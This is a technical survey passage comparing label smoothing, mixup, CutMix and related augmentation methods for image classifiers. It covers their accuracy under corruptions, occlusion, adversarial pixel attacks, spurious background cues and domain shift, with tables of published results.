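The table below compares what each method does to a cat picture. For methods that use a partner picture, the partner shows a dog and λ is 0.75. Label smoothing uses ε = 0.1 with ten classes, and the object-aware row uses relative mode with the object sizes from the example above.

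| Method | Pixels | Label | Target in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label smoothing | Unchanged | Share ε spread evenly over all classes | Cat 0.91, every other class 0.01 |
| Cutout | One square erased | Unchanged hard label | Cat 1 |
| Mixup | Weighted average of two pictures | Two labels, with the same weights as the pixels | Cat 0.75, dog 0.25 |
| CutMix | Box filled from a second picture | Two labels, weighted by area | Cat 0.75, dog 0.25 |
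| Object-aware CutMix | Same as CutMix | Two labels, weighted by how much of each object is visible | Cat 0.68, dog 0.32 |
| MixCut | Weighted average of two pictures, then one square erased | Two labels, weighted as in mixup and unaffected by the erasure | Cat 0.75, dog 0.25 |

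## Accuracy on corrupted, occluded and otherwise changed images

Most of the accuracy figures given so far were measured on images similar to the training data. In 2019 Chun and colleagues tested label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, alone and in combination, on altered images. The study used networks that are now old and it predates MixCut, but it is still useful because it compares the methods under the same conditions.

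The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method, using the training scheme from the CutMix paper. They measured errors on clean pictures, on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, on pictures with a black square hiding the central quarter of the image, and on pictures altered by a one-step adversarial attack. They also tested ShakeDrop, which adds random noise inside the network during training without changing the pictures or labels. ShakeDrop is a good reference point because any method that improves accuracy in general should also help somewhat on damaged pictures.

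| Training | Clean | Occluded | One-step attack | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 23.68 | 46.01 | 91.85 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| Label smoothing | 22.31 | 44.35 | 73.60 | 77.08 | 82.30 | 61.72 | 77.33 | 74.44 |
| ShakeDrop | 22.03 | 42.98 | 87.19 | 76.13 | 83.42 | 61.56 | 78.69 | 74.87 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 29.72 | 88.50 | 79.94 | 85.37 | 65.34 | 81.87 | 78.01 |
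| Mixup | 22.58 | 44.20 | 75.60 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 22.41 | 42.31 | 69.43 | 65.36 | 82.95 | 53.37 | 73.94 | 69.14 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 30.09 | 69.04 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 21.87 | 31.51 | 67.41 | 77.01 | 84.61 | 63.13 | 81.56 | 76.55 |

Lower is better in every column. The clean, occluded and attack columns give the percentage of images the network misclassified. The last five columns, the mCE and the four corruption groups, give errors relative to AlexNet's. The paper labels the four groups as plain error rates, but their average, weighted by the number of corruptions in each group, matches the mCE, so they must be relative too.

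Label smoothing lowered the mCE by 3.1 points. ShakeDrop with hard labels had a similar clean error and lowered the mCE by about as much, so label smoothing's gain on corrupted images is roughly what its better clean accuracy would predict. Mixup improved clean accuracy less than either of them but lowered the mCE by 5.7 points. Adding label smoothing to mixup brought the mCE to 69.14 with almost no change in clean error, and most of the further improvement was on noise and weather corruptions. This slightly beat the best result Chun and colleagues knew of, 69.3, which came from training on images repainted in artistic styles.

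CutMix had the lowest clean error in the table but the highest mCE. It did help with occlusion. The black square raised the CutMix network's error by 8.5 points, compared with 22 points for the ordinary network. Cutout's error rose by 6.8 points, but unlike CutMix, it trains on images with blank squares.

### The trade-offs on CIFAR-100

Chun and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, PyramidNet-200, and also measured calibration and out-of-distribution detection. The detection column gives each method's error at the best confidence threshold, averaged over seven unfamiliar datasets, two of them pure noise. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

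| Training | Clean | One-step attack | Corrupted | Occluded | ECE | Detection error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 16.45 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 72.19 | 8.00 | 18.05 |
| Label smoothing | 16.73 | 82.82 | 46.50 | 74.40 | 2.51 | 17.59 |
| Cutout | 16.53 | 91.07 | 51.65 | 27.00 | 7.67 | 28.73 |
| Mixup | 15.63 | 63.85 | 42.81 | 56.80 | 7.89 | 39.09 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 15.91 | 55.84 | 42.20 | 57.60 | 15.20 | 28.56 |
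| CutMix | 14.23 | 88.88 | 49.83 | 32.16 | 4.92 | 10.95 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 15.55 | 74.00 | 51.01 | 35.68 | 7.91 | 13.56 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing raised the error on corrupted images from 45.1% to 46.5%, whereas on ImageNet it lowered the mean corruption error (mCE). The error on clean images also rose slightly on CIFAR-100 and fell on ImageNet, so clean and corrupted error moved in the same direction on both datasets. Label smoothing's only large benefit on CIFAR-100 was better calibration.

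Mixup was the best single method on corrupted pictures and by far the worst at detecting unfamiliar ones. CutMix had the lowest detection error in the table but made almost five more mistakes per hundred corrupted pictures than ordinary training. Combining methods did not reliably combine their benefits. Adding label smoothing to mixup nearly doubled the calibration error, which Chun and colleagues attribute to confidence that had become too low. It also barely changed the error on corrupted pictures, although that error had improved greatly on ImageNet. The tables have no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

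Later studies agree more about CutMix than about mixup. In *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*, Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer ResNet several times with each method, on top of ordinary flips, crops and rotations. CutMix raised the average error from 21.2% to 28.2% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 47.1% to 54.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100. Mixup lowered the error by two percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-100 and had no clear effect on corrupted CIFAR-10. They say they struggled to get good results from either method, so careful tuning may produce lower errors.

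The harm from CutMix depends on which corruptions the test includes. *IPMix* (2023) reports results on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten further corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. The error was 60.2% with ordinary training, 57.8% with CutMix and 54.1% with mixup. CutMix helped about as much as it usually does on clean images, and mixup again helped more.

### Why mixup and CutMix help with different changes

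Lowering a picture's contrast means averaging it with a flat grey:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,m$$

where $m$ is a uniform picture of average brightness. This is the mixup formula for pixels with grey in place of the second photograph. A network trained with mixup has therefore had a great deal of practice at recognising faint objects behind a veil of something else, and fog puts it in much the same position. Noise is less similar, since it changes every pixel independently, while a second photograph is mostly smooth.

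A test in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* fits this account. Small networks learned from a larger teacher's outputs on mixup images. One of them almost exactly matched the baseline's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, 81.1%, so better overall accuracy can't explain differences on damaged images. The results at the highest severity are below.

| Corruption | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with mixup and a teacher |
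| --- | --- | --- |
| Low contrast | 26.9% | 51.3% |
| Fog | 46.9% | 53.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Pixelation | 19.5% | 14.1% |

The paper suggests that mixup's smooth blends make a network depend on the overall spatial structure of a picture, which severe pixelation breaks into blocks. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the teacher may account for part of the difference and the paper contradicts itself about whether its baseline was trained with mixup.

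CutMix trains the network to recognise a dog from part of its body, which should help when a dog is partly hidden. But the visible part stays sharp in training, so the network can still rely on fine local detail such as fur, which noise and compression damage across the whole image. Cutout also leaves the visible pixels sharp. On CIFAR-100, Chun and colleagues found that it raised the error on noisy images from 74.6% to 89.8%, compared with increases of four or five points for blur, weather and digital corruptions.

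*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) offers some indirect support. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and uses several attention heads to pass information between them. The paper measured how far each head reaches after training on CIFAR-100. The shortest reach was 0.021 with only CutMix and 0.315 with only label smoothing, which was almost the same as with neither method. AutoAugment, which alters pictures one at a time, improved accuracy as much as CutMix did but left the shortest reach at 0.254. So CutMix seems to push a network towards local detail. The experiment did not include corrupted pictures, so the link between local attention and poor results under noise remains a conjecture.

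The advantage of CutMix under occlusion also depends on the network. In *MergeMix* (2025), a DeiT-Small transformer trained on ImageNet with CutMix beat one trained with mixup at all ten levels of occlusion. The lead was 1.4 points at the lightest level and stayed near one point over most of the range. It grew only at the heaviest levels, reaching 6.6 points (39.7% against 33.1%). For the ResNet-50 of Chun and colleagues, the gap was already 14 points with only a quarter of the picture hidden. The two tests may hide different parts of the picture, so the gaps are hard to compare directly.

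### Matching the softening to the damage

Heinonen and colleagues damage the training images. Unlike ordinary label smoothing, their method softens each label according to how much of the image is left. They call this data mollification, an idea borrowed from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse gradual damage.

For each training picture, the method chooses at random between adding noise, blurring and doing nothing. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength. A noisy picture is

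$$x_t = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\big)\,x + \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\big)\,n$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared cosine divided by the squared sine, and the smoothing strength depends on it:

$$\varepsilon_t = \left(\frac{1}{1+\text{SNR}(t)}\right)^{k} = \sin^{2k}\!\big(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\big)$$

The target is then the usual smoothed label with $\varepsilon_t$ in place of a fixed ε. The exponent $k$ controls how fast the label fades. With $k = 1$ and ten classes, a cat picture gets these targets:

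| $t$ | Weight of picture | Weight of noise | $\varepsilon_t$ | Target for cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

By default, $t$ follows a Beta(1, 2) distribution, which makes mild damage more likely than severe damage and has a mean of one third. The average smoothing strength for noisy images is then about 0.30, three times the usual fixed value.

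A blurred picture contains no added noise, so it needs another measure of what is left. Heinonen and colleagues compressed blurred pictures as PNG files and used the file size to estimate the remaining information. On their blur schedule, which runs from 0.3 pixels to the full width of the picture on a logarithmic scale, file size falls roughly in a straight line as $t$ rises. They therefore set $\varepsilon_t = t^k$. On a picture 64 pixels wide, $t = 1/3$ gives a blur of about 1.8 pixels and, with $k = 1$, a smoothing strength of 0.33. (The file-size ratio printed beside this formula falls as the blur grows, so it must be upside down. The version with $t^k$ behaves as the text describes.)

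The table shows average errors over repeated runs, before and after adding mollification to four kinds of training. TrivialAugment alters each picture in one randomly chosen way, such as rotating it or changing its colours.

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Clean CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips, crops and rotations | 21.2% → 10.2% | 47.1% → 34.7% | 23.2% → 27.0% |
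| The same with mixup | 21.9% → 9.4% | 45.1% → 32.3% | 21.3% → 23.3% |
| The same with CutMix | 28.2% → 10.7% | 54.3% → 34.7% | 22.6% → 22.5% |
| The same with TrivialAugment | 12.2% → 7.7% | 36.8% → 28.4% | 20.2% → 20.5% |

These gains are much larger than those from label smoothing, mixup or CutMix alone, and better accuracy on clean images cannot explain them, since clean errors mostly stayed level or rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding mollification to TrivialAugment lowered the error by 9 to 16 points on each of the 15 corruptions, including weather effects that were not used in training.

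On ImageNet, the improvement was concentrated in fewer kinds of corruption. Heinonen and colleagues trained an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs, with or without mollification. When training also used flips, crops and rotations, mollification lowered the average error on corrupted images from 61.2% to 57.1%. About 86% of that improvement came from three kinds of noise and one kind of blur, which closely resemble the damage added in training. Error under JPEG compression rose by about one percentage point. Training from scratch might spread the benefit to more kinds of corruption, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation.

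None of these comparisons separates the effect of softened labels from the effect of training on altered pictures. A network trained on noisy pictures should do better on noisy pictures whatever its labels are. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same network twice on the same kinds of altered pictures, once with hard labels and once with labels softened according to the strength of the alteration. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. Training without any of these alterations gave 45.5%.

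| Alteration in training | Hard labels | Matched soft labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise over the whole picture | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| Noise in one square | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| One rectangle erased | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Strong random cropping | 46.1% | 43.5% |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and softening the labels to match added almost nothing. With cropping, softening improved accuracy on clean pictures but made the network less robust on all three datasets that Siedel and colleagues tested. The steepest softening schedule for TrivialAugment caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 31.0% to 26.4% on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet pictures. Siedel and colleagues suggest that a network needs confident labels on strongly altered pictures to learn that the alteration doesn't matter.

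So most of the gain from mollification probably comes from the noise and blur. The question is not fully settled, because Siedel and colleagues used milder noise than Heinonen and colleagues, whose training images range up to pure noise. A hard label of "cat" on pure noise would train the network on something false. Siedel and colleagues also found that when they erased rectangles from images, softening helped clean accuracy more as the rectangles got larger. Matched labels may therefore be useful mainly because they make it safe to train on more heavily damaged images.

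*InstructMixup* (2026) also suggests that gains of this kind do not require softened labels. The method edits important regions of a picture and always keeps the original hard label. It reduced ImageNet error by 2.5 points on clean pictures and 5.5 points on pictures with Gaussian noise, compared with its baseline.

### New photographs, paintings and sketches

Researchers generate corruptions by formula, but natural changes are harder to describe, so they test those with new collections of images. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 photographs collected about a decade after the original set, following the same procedure. ImageNet-R has 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has more than 50,000 drawings covering all 1,000 classes.

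Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually do better on these sets too, so a raw gain says little about robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this with a quantity called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - g\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $g$, fitted to a large collection of networks, predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. A positive value means that the network $f$ is more accurate on the new set than $g$ predicts.

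On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was −0.54 points for a ResNet-50 trained with mixup and −0.39 for a ResNet-101 trained with CutMix. Many networks trained without either method had similar values, and with 10,000 pictures, half a point could be due to chance. FixResNet-50, a ResNet-50 adjusted for larger test pictures, scored 79.0% on ImageNet without CutMix and 79.7% with it, but its effective robustness fell from −0.67 to −1.22. These methods improve accuracy on new photographs, but by no more than the networks' ImageNet accuracy predicts.

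For renditions and sketches, the evidence comes from whole training recipes. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Several were trained with modern recipes from the timm and TorchVision software libraries. Such recipes typically include mixup and CutMix among many other changes, and the study does not measure the effect of each change separately. The table gives accuracy, so higher is better.

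| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 63.1% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| timm A3 | 77.6% | 65.0% | 41.0% | 35.9% | 24.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 65.4% | 50.8% | 41.0% | 28.5% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 68.7% | 50.9% | 40.6% | 29.2% |
| TorchVision V2 | 80.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 63.7% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 32.6% |

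AugMix blends several altered copies of the same picture, and DeepAugment uses a second network to distort pictures. Both keep the original class label. AugMix and the timm A3 recipe had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but AugMix was about ten points better on corrupted pictures, five on renditions and four on sketches. A3 was little or no better than the original recipe on those three sets. The two strongest modern recipes only matched AugMix on them, although they were nearly three points more accurate on ImageNet. The best network on all three sets had slightly lower ImageNet accuracy than the original recipe.

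Accuracy on renditions and sketches can therefore improve greatly without mixing classes or softening labels, and higher accuracy on ordinary images does not guarantee such gains. It is still unclear how much mixup, CutMix or label smoothing contributes on its own. Although these test sets are now standard, recent controlled tests of the individual methods on them appear to be lacking.

### Adversarial attacks

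The one-step attack in the tests by Chun and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It works out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss and moves them all at once:

$$x' = x + b\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

The attack's budget $b$ is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. On ImageNet, label smoothing, mixup and CutMix each cut the error under this attack by 16 to 23 points, but on CIFAR-100 CutMix raised it slightly.

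Such gains are easy to misread because the attack relies on the slope of the loss. A method can defeat the attack by making the slope uninformative, an effect called gradient masking, without removing the model's weakness. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger test, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slope after each one, and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

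Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show how much the choice of attack can change the result. They used CIFAR-10 and a smoothing strength of 0.9, which sets the target to 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. They chose this strength because it gave the best results against PGD; smoothing had little effect below about 0.3. The table compares the smoothed network's accuracy with that of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

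| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing (ε = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.9% | 67.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 74.8% |
| PGD aimed at different classes, 18 restarts | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points | 49.1% | 0.2% |

Label smoothing looks better than adversarial training against the standard attacks but offers no protection against the strongest. In the middle of the table, a 20-step attack did less harm to the smoothed network than a single-step attack, which is a warning sign. Fu and colleagues explain that the slope near the original picture often points the wrong way, and that restarting the attack from another point avoids this problem. The smoothed network also failed against adversarial pictures made for an ordinary network, which don't depend on the smoothed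 network's slopes. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found the same masking of slopes when it added heavy label smoothing to adversarial training.

Mixup's gains are similarly fragile. In one test by Verma and colleagues, mixup raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.3% to 71.5%. Manifold mixup did even better against FGSM but brought no significant improvement against PGD, a stronger attack. Verma and colleagues had expected this, because mixing trains the network only along the lines between examples, while an attacker can move an image in any direction. Some later papers still report only FGSM. *Region Mixup* (2024) omits PGD on the grounds that the attack is strong enough to make any improvement practically irrelevant.

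A little resistance to attack may remain when the attack's budget is very small. Gavrikov and Keuper ran a 40-step PGD attack with a sixteenth of the usual budget. The original ResNet-50 kept 18.4% accuracy and the TorchVision recipe 39.9%, while the best adversarially trained network kept 66.4%. CutMix can also help when added to adversarial training. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a network trained with both kept 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a demanding suite of attacks, at the full budget of 8/255. Further checks found no sign of gradient masking.

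## Misleading cues and new domains

A classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels may learn to rely on the ground, because most photographed cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) uses this example to explain spurious cues. A classifier that relies on the ground will label a cow on a beach as a camel, even if the photograph is clear.

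Suppose the training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, 90% of the cows are on grass, and 90% of the camels are on sand. One network uses only the ground to classify each image, and another uses only the animal. The table gives the lowest average loss each can reach, with ε = 0.1 for label smoothing.

| Targets | Ground only | Animal only | Advantage of using the animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
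| Hard labels | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Label smoothing | 0.405 | 0.199 | 0.206 |

On grass, the ground-only network gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 with hard labels and 0.86 with smoothing, so its answers stay the same. Smoothing softens the targets of typical and atypical pictures by the same amount, and grass remains good evidence for "cow". In this example, smoothing also reduces the advantage of using the animal by about a third. If every cow were on grass and every camel on sand, the two networks would reach the same loss with either hard or smoothed labels. Real networks learn a mixture of both features, and the lowest possible loss does not determine which they learn first, so the example shows only that smoothing does not necessarily help.

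### What random mixing does to a cue

Mixup changes the background too, but it mixes the background and the label in the same proportion. If it blends a cow on grass with a camel on sand at λ = 0.7, the result is 70% cow and 70% grass, with a target of 0.7 for "cow". The amount of grass therefore predicts the target as well as the amount of cow does. Across all random pairs in the example, the correlation between grass and "cow" is 0.8 both before and after mixing.

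Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, derive a similar result for a linear classifier trained with squared error on unlimited data. Its weights are $b = \text{cov}(x)^{-1}\,\text{cov}(x, y)$, and random mixing multiplies both covariances by the same number:

$$\text{cov}(\tilde x) = \kappa\,\text{cov}(x), \qquad \text{cov}(\tilde x, \tilde y) = \kappa\,\text{cov}(x, y), \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] + \mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]$$

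The factor κ cancels, so mixup produces the same classifier as ordinary training, with the same reliance on the background. Mixup can change what deep networks learn because they are not linear, but nothing in the procedure separates the animal from the background.

CutMix has the same weakness, since it weights the labels by the area of the pasted patch, which usually includes background. It can even strengthen the misleading cue, because a patch from a camel picture that contains only sand still gives "camel" a share of the target, as in the ghost labels that Nauen and colleagues counted.

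In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that adding mixup, CutMix and colour jitter (random changes to a picture's colours) when training a pre-trained ResNet-50 could greatly reduce accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 74.9% to 74.3%. But when they removed the few training pictures that break the link between bird and background, adding the three methods lowered it from 33.4% to 15.9%. Worst-group accuracy also fell by 22 to 58 points on all six versions of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change in the test.

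Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these augmentations reinforce the bias towards backgrounds. On Waterbirds they rule out underfitting, because accuracy on the validation pictures was similar with and without the augmentations. But they did not test the three augmentations separately, and colour jitter may have caused part of the damage, particularly for dog breeds that differ in colour.

### Choosing which pictures to mix

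Yao and colleagues' method, LISA, avoids random pairs. It requires a domain label for each example, such as the type of background or the hospital that supplied a slide. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples, and draw λ from a Beta(2, 2) distribution.
2. Choose one of two variants at random, with a probability tuned for each dataset.
3. In the same-label variant, pair each example with one that has the same label but comes from a different domain. In the same-domain variant, pair it with one from the same domain that has a different label.
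4. Mix the inputs and labels of each pair, and update the network.

Here is what each variant does to a picture of a cow on grass when λ = 0.7, with a typical random pair for comparison.

| Pairing | Partner | Background | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (typical pair) | Camel on sand | 70% grass, 30% sand | Cow 0.7, camel 0.3 |
| Same label, different domain | Cow on sand | 70% grass, 30% sand | Cow 1 |
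| Same domain, different label | Camel on grass | All grass | Cow 0.7, camel 0.3 |

In the same-label variant, mixed cow pictures and mixed camel pictures are both, on average, half grass and half sand, so the background no longer predicts the label. In the same-domain variant, the background stays constant while the target changes, so the model can only predict the change from the animals.

Same-label mixing leaves the target hard, so any benefit cannot come from uncertainty in the labels. Both variants also need some training examples that break the usual pattern. If the training set has no cows on sand, for example, there are no suitable partners to mix.

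### Worst-group results

Yao and colleagues tested LISA on Waterbirds and three other datasets with strong spurious cues. In the coloured-digit dataset, the network must tell low digits from high ones, and the colours that go with the two classes in training are mostly swapped in the test. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score about 75%. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the roughly 163,000 training pictures show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to tell whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women act as the cue.

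The table gives worst-group accuracy. Upweighting makes examples from rare groups count for more in training. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Random mixing | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
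| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Random mixing and upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| GroupDRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

"Random mixing" means ordinary mixup on the digits and birds, CutMix on CelebA, and manifold mixup on the comments. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points on Waterbirds but raised it by 11.2 points on CivilComments. On the coloured digits, it seems to have made the colour cue more prominent. A simple classifier could recover a digit's colour from the network's logits 83% of the time after ordinary training, 92% after random mixing and 58% after LISA.

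LISA beat random mixing on all four datasets, by 5 to 70 points. It beat upweighting, which doesn't mix examples, by only 1 to 7 points. Yao and colleagues also repeated three of the tests with equal numbers of examples in every group, which removes the cue. LISA then did about as well as ordinary training and slightly worse than random mixing. They conclude that LISA works by cancelling the cue, since a general benefit from augmentation would have remained once the groups were balanced.

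### Mixing or resampling

Choosing which pictures to pair also changes how often each one appears in training. Suppose 90 pictures show cows on grass and 10 show cows on sand. Same-label pairing gives each grass picture a sand partner, so in one pass each sand picture appears about ten times and each grass picture about once. The backgrounds would be balanced even if the pictures were never blended.

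Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested this by choosing pairs as selective mixing does but leaving the examples unmixed. They randomly dropped half the examples to keep the batch size the same. Any improvement over ordinary training must therefore come from the change in sampling. They ran most comparisons nine times on each of five datasets.

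On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixing did no better than sampling every combination of bird and background equally often. Ordinary mixup did worse than plain training, as Yao and colleagues also found. On CivilComments, the best pairing rule worked better without mixing. For both datasets, that rule was to pair examples from the same domain with different labels, which is the LISA variant with soft targets. Its advantage there does not depend on soft targets, because it persists when every picture keeps its own hard label.

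Mixing did help on some of the other datasets. On Yearbook, where the task is to predict the sex of people in school portraits from different periods, same-label mixing beat ordinary training. Pairing by label alone leaves the class proportions unchanged, so Teney and colleagues attribute this gain to the mixing itself. Balancing the classes as well gave the best result. On paper titles and hospital records, ordinary mixup and resampling each helped, and using both gave roughly the sum of their separate gains.

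The resampling helped partly because the classes in these datasets happen to be more balanced in the test data than in the training data. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of Yearbook, the methods that had helped became harmful. Someone deploying a classifier usually doesn't know which way the class proportions will shift.

The 1.2-point lead over upweighting that Yao and colleagues reported on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that mixing matters on that dataset. Teney and colleagues also found that published results for supposedly identical methods varied considerably, so they re-ran every method in the same code.

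### Later methods that keep hard labels

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) applies same-label mixing to language without needing domain labels. Its method, InterpoLL, first trains a small network, which tends to learn the easy cues, and counts the examples that this network gets wrong as exceptions. The main network then blends its internal features for each typical example with those of an exception from the same class. The exception contributes at most half of the blend, and the label stays hard.

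In one test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, it usually does when the two share most of their words, but "the judge saw the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer saw the judge". The HANS test set contains many such pairs.

| Training | HANS accuracy | CivilComments, minority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 66.9% |
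| LISA | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 73.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed within half a point of 85% for all four methods. On HANS, blending typical examples with exceptions from a different class worked less well than blending them with exceptions from the same class. Mixup's gain of seven points on HANS is further evidence that random mixing can help with text. InterpoLL also trains the network on more of the exceptions, so resampling may explain part of its gain. But it beat a method that gives misclassified examples more weight, which scored 71.8% on HANS and 69.9% on CivilComments.

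None of these pairing methods can break the link between a cue and a label when the training data contains no exceptions. For that case, Roder and Schweighofer propose cutting out the object and pasting it onto a background from another picture, while keeping the object's hard label. This breaks the link because, unlike in CutMix, the background moves without its label. They trained a small network on 287 roughly marked bird pictures to find the objects. On Waterbirds without exceptions in the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.4% to 92.2%.

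### New hospitals, cameras and styles

A new domain may not reverse any cue. Yao and colleagues tested LISA on five datasets of this kind, mixing only examples with the same label, so every target stayed hard. In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a tissue slide from a new hospital contains a tumour. In FMoW, it identifies what a satellite picture shows and is scored on the worst region. In RxRx1, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments some cells received, and the test uses new laboratory batches. The Amazon score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of new reviewers, and in MetaShift the model distinguishes cats from dogs against new backgrounds.

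| Dataset | Ordinary | Random mixing | Same-label mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 71.2% | 77.1% |
| FMoW | 32.8% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| Amazon | 53.8% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| MetaShift | 52.1% | 51.3% | 54.2% |

The experiments used CutMix on the four image datasets and manifold mixup on the Amazon reviews. Same-label mixing did best on all five datasets, although several margins were small and the Camelyon17 results varied by about six points between runs. Random mixing, the only method here with soft targets, did worse than ordinary training on three of the five.

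Breaking a link between domain and label cannot explain all of these gains. Camelyon17 and RxRx1 had almost no such link, and on those two datasets and FMoW, mixing any two pictures of the same class regardless of domain gave the best results. On MetaShift, where the link was strong, LISA's lead over the best competing method grew from 1.2 points for a small change of background to 3.3 for the largest.

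The broadest comparison comes from DomainBed, a test suite introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It holds out each domain in turn for testing and trains on the others. The study tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, repeated everything three times, and trained 45,900 networks. Its version of mixup blends examples from different domains, whatever their labels, so the targets are often soft. The table shows accuracy with settings chosen using data from the training domains.

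| Dataset | Plain training | Mixup across domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Rotated digits | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 41.2% | 39.6% |
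| Average | 67.0% | 67.1% |

Plain training and mixup also had nearly equal averages under the other two ways of choosing settings (63.8% against 63.6%, and 68.9% against 69.0%). Mixup's gain on Office-Home and its loss on DomainNet appeared under all three, so they are probably real, but its gain on Terra Incognita almost vanished under the other two. No method in the study beat plain training by more than one point on average. Plain training was a strong baseline that used a pre-trained network and, on everything except the digits, random crops and colour changes.

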